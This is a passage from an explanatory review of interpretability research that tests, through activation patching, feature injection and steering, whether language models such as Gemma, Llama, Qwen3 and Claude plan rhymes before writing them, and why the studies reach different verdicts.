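3. After about layer 30, replacing the last word's activations has little effect, because the copy already exists. Replacing the newline's activations now changes the rhyme, in up to 63% of samples at layer 33.

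Ma and Rui call this a handoff. They traced it to five attention heads. At the newline, three of these put at least 95% of their attention on the last word. When Ma and Rui changed only the information that passed from the last word to the newline through the five heads, the rhyme switched in 57% of samples. The same change through randomly chosen heads had no effect. But in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, patching the last word changed the rhyme at every layer and patching the newline did so at none, so these models seem to keep getting the rhyme from the last word itself.

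The test used only five prompt pairs, and the 63% has a confidence interval from 48% to 78%. But Ma and Rui found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison of the three largest models with steering directions from ten rhyme families. Newline steering between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma-3-27B succeeded 85% to 95% of the time. Maar and colleagues had also singled out this model, using different prompts.

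The handoff shows where Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme, but the copy may again encode only a sound, not a chosen ending. Ma and Rui did not measure whether the copy affects the words leading up to the rhyme, and their prompts already supplied the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". The model can also rhyme without the copy. When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma-3-27B's attention to either the newline or the first line's last word, it still rhymed well. It failed to rhyme only when they blocked both.

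### What the prolepsis paper replicated

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first released in April 2026, Éric Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean that a network commits to an answer early and no later layer corrects it. The paper includes a version of the Claude experiment on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

One prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its final word: "She wandered in the dark about, And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and injected a feature for "around", one position at a time. The probability that Gemma would output "around" next stayed near 5 in 100 million for interventions at every position except the last, where it rose to 46%. In Llama, a similar intervention raised the probability of "that" to 78%, again at the last position.

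The April version presented this as a replication of the planning site in Claude. But in Claude the effective position was the newline, with a whole line still to write, whereas here it was immediately before the rhyme word, where a model that improvises would also respond. In a July correction, Jacopin stated that the newline has no causal effect in these two models, and that the result replicates only the concentration of the effect at a single position.

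Jacopin tried 136 combinations of prompt and injected feature in Gemma, and the effect peaked at the last position in 95 of them (70%). Most of the others had very weak effects at every position. Jacopin notes that the 70% matches the figure for Claude, but the Claude figure is the share of poems that ended in an injected word.

Jacopin also tried six other methods of changing the rhyme, including steering with average differences, and none made the target word the model's first choice. The same kind of steering did change a factual answer from "Paris" to "Berlin", with a probability of 39%. In the first version of the paper, Jacopin concluded that only transcoder features can reveal planning. After Maar and colleagues reported their results, Jacopin limited this claim to the six methods tested.

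*Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin's September follow-up, reported the control most relevant to the single peak. Randomly chosen features also had their largest effect at the last position, in 10 of 10 trials on Gemma and 9 of 10 on Llama. The peak's location is therefore weak evidence about rhyme, since a feature injected right before the output influences it most directly. The size of the effect is more informative, because no random feature raised the word it most promotes above 0.3%, while "around" reached 48% and "that" reached 85% at the best strengths.

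The follow-up also had the models write a whole line, as in the Claude experiment. When Jacopin injected "around" at the newline, Gemma began the line with that word in 703 of 720 samples but did not change its rhyme to match. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

The evidence for an irreversible commitment is weaker. After injecting "around", Jacopin added a feature for "back" in the last three layers, at up to twice the strength, and "around" became slightly more likely. But this test used only one feature for "back" in one prompt, and a different feature might have reversed the choice. In the follow-up, replacing one injected feature with another changed the size of the effect in a Qwen3 model by a factor of almost 10,000.

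Jacopin also suggests that a network needs more than 16 layers to retain a rhyme, because the 16-layer Llama rhymes less reliably than the 26-layer Gemma. Ma and Rui's results count against this. Replacing the last word's activations in a Llama 3 model of the same size switched the rhyme in 59% of samples, so the model can retain a rhyme until the end of the next line.

### Why the verdicts differ

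| Study | Planned item | Where it looks | Intervention | Pass condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Word | Any earlier position | Subtract features that promote the word | The next word and an intermediate word change, and the planned word disappears | Gemma-2-2B improvises the carrot couplet but plans in some coding tasks |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Word in short sentences, sound in couplets | End of the prompt or first line | Suppress or boost features | The item appears later, and the words before it prepare for it | Larger Qwen3 models plan "an accountant", but plan couplets forward only |
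| Maar and colleagues | Sound in couplets, noun in answers | End of the first line or question | Add an average difference | The new rhyme or noun appears more often, and the words before it favour it | All 23 models plan |
| Ma and Rui | Sound | Last word of the first line, and newline | Replace activations | The line ends on the other prompt's rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B has a planning site at the newline |
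| *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* | Word | Every position in a prompt that stops before the rhyme word | Suppress one rhyme group and inject a word from another | The injected word becomes likely at one position only | Passes, but at the last position |
| *Planning or Improvisation?* | Word, then sound | Newline before a whole line | Inject features, then replace activations | The line ends on the new rhyme | No plan found at the newline in three small models |

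Whether Gemma-2-2B appears to plan its rhymes depends on the test. Nainani and colleagues looked for a planned word and concluded that the model improvises. Maar and colleagues looked for a sound and counted the model as planning, because they could change the sound at the last word of the first line. Jacopin could influence the rhyme word only right before the output. Jacopin also replaced all of the newline's activations with those from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain.

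All these measurements fit a model that stores the rhyme sound at the last word of the first line and retrieves it while writing the second. Nainani and colleagues' test for planned words could miss this stored sound, and Jacopin's patching at the newline would miss it. If so, the disagreement is mostly about whether to call this planning. That depends on how early the model retrieves the sound and whether it uses the sound to prepare the ending.

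Two experiments that combine these methods would test this account. The first would apply Ma and Rui's test at the last word to Jacopin's pairs of poems, which suit it well. If replacing that word's activations switched the rhyme, it would confirm that patching can redirect this model, which the newline experiment alone does not establish. The other experiment would steer the last word of the carrot line towards another sound. If words early in the second line then changed to suit the new ending, the conclusion that the model improvises would be too strong.

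Maar and colleagues' finding for "all 23 models" counts a representation at either the last word or the newline, while Ma and Rui's finding for "only Gemma-3-27B" concerns the newline, so the two do not contradict each other. Where both studies tested the same kind of intervention, their results agree well. The intervention works at the last word in most models and at the newline in very few. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, so their finding does not cover Gemma-2-9B.

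Results on backward planning in Qwen3 conflict. Hanna and Ameisen found that steered lines were no better than the original lines at leading to the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that steered lines favoured the new rhyme, even with the first line removed. Both groups intervened at the end of the first line and examined the wording of the second, so at least one result must depend on details of the test.

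One possible reason is that Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it completed the lines, which could have hidden a small benefit from the wording. They also had the model complete the steered lines without further steering, but they left the first line in place, and the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. Another possible reason is that they changed only features for sounds, while the average differences may also have changed the subject.

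Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the models Hanna and Ameisen's original and steered lines with the first line and last word removed. If the steered lines led to the new rhyme more often than the original lines did, their wording had set up that rhyme and the earlier comparison was too insensitive. Researchers could then apply the sound features to Maar and colleagues' prompts. If the advantage disappeared there, subject matter would be the more likely explanation for the positive result.

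A smaller conflict probably comes from the choice of layer to steer. Jacopin reran part of Maar and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.2 3B and found that steering cut the share of lines that rhymed from 60% to 30%. *Planning or Improvisation?* describes this as reproducing Maar and colleagues' main result, but they had reported that lines switch to the new rhyme as well as losing the old one. Jacopin steered at a layer about four-fifths of the way through the network, while Maar and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, which for the last word was usually much earlier. Rerunning the test at an earlier layer and counting new rhymes would show whether any disagreement remains.

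The difference between Claude 3.5 Haiku and most open models may be harder to resolve. Size alone cannot explain it, because Gemma-3-27B uses the newline and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not, though Jacopin suggests that a plan at the newline may appear only above a certain size. Gemma-2-9B is the smallest model in which these studies found a strong effect at the newline. They found a rhyme sound there, and steering the model towards a particular word had only a modest effect, so a planned word like Claude's "rabbit" has not yet been found at the newline of an open model.
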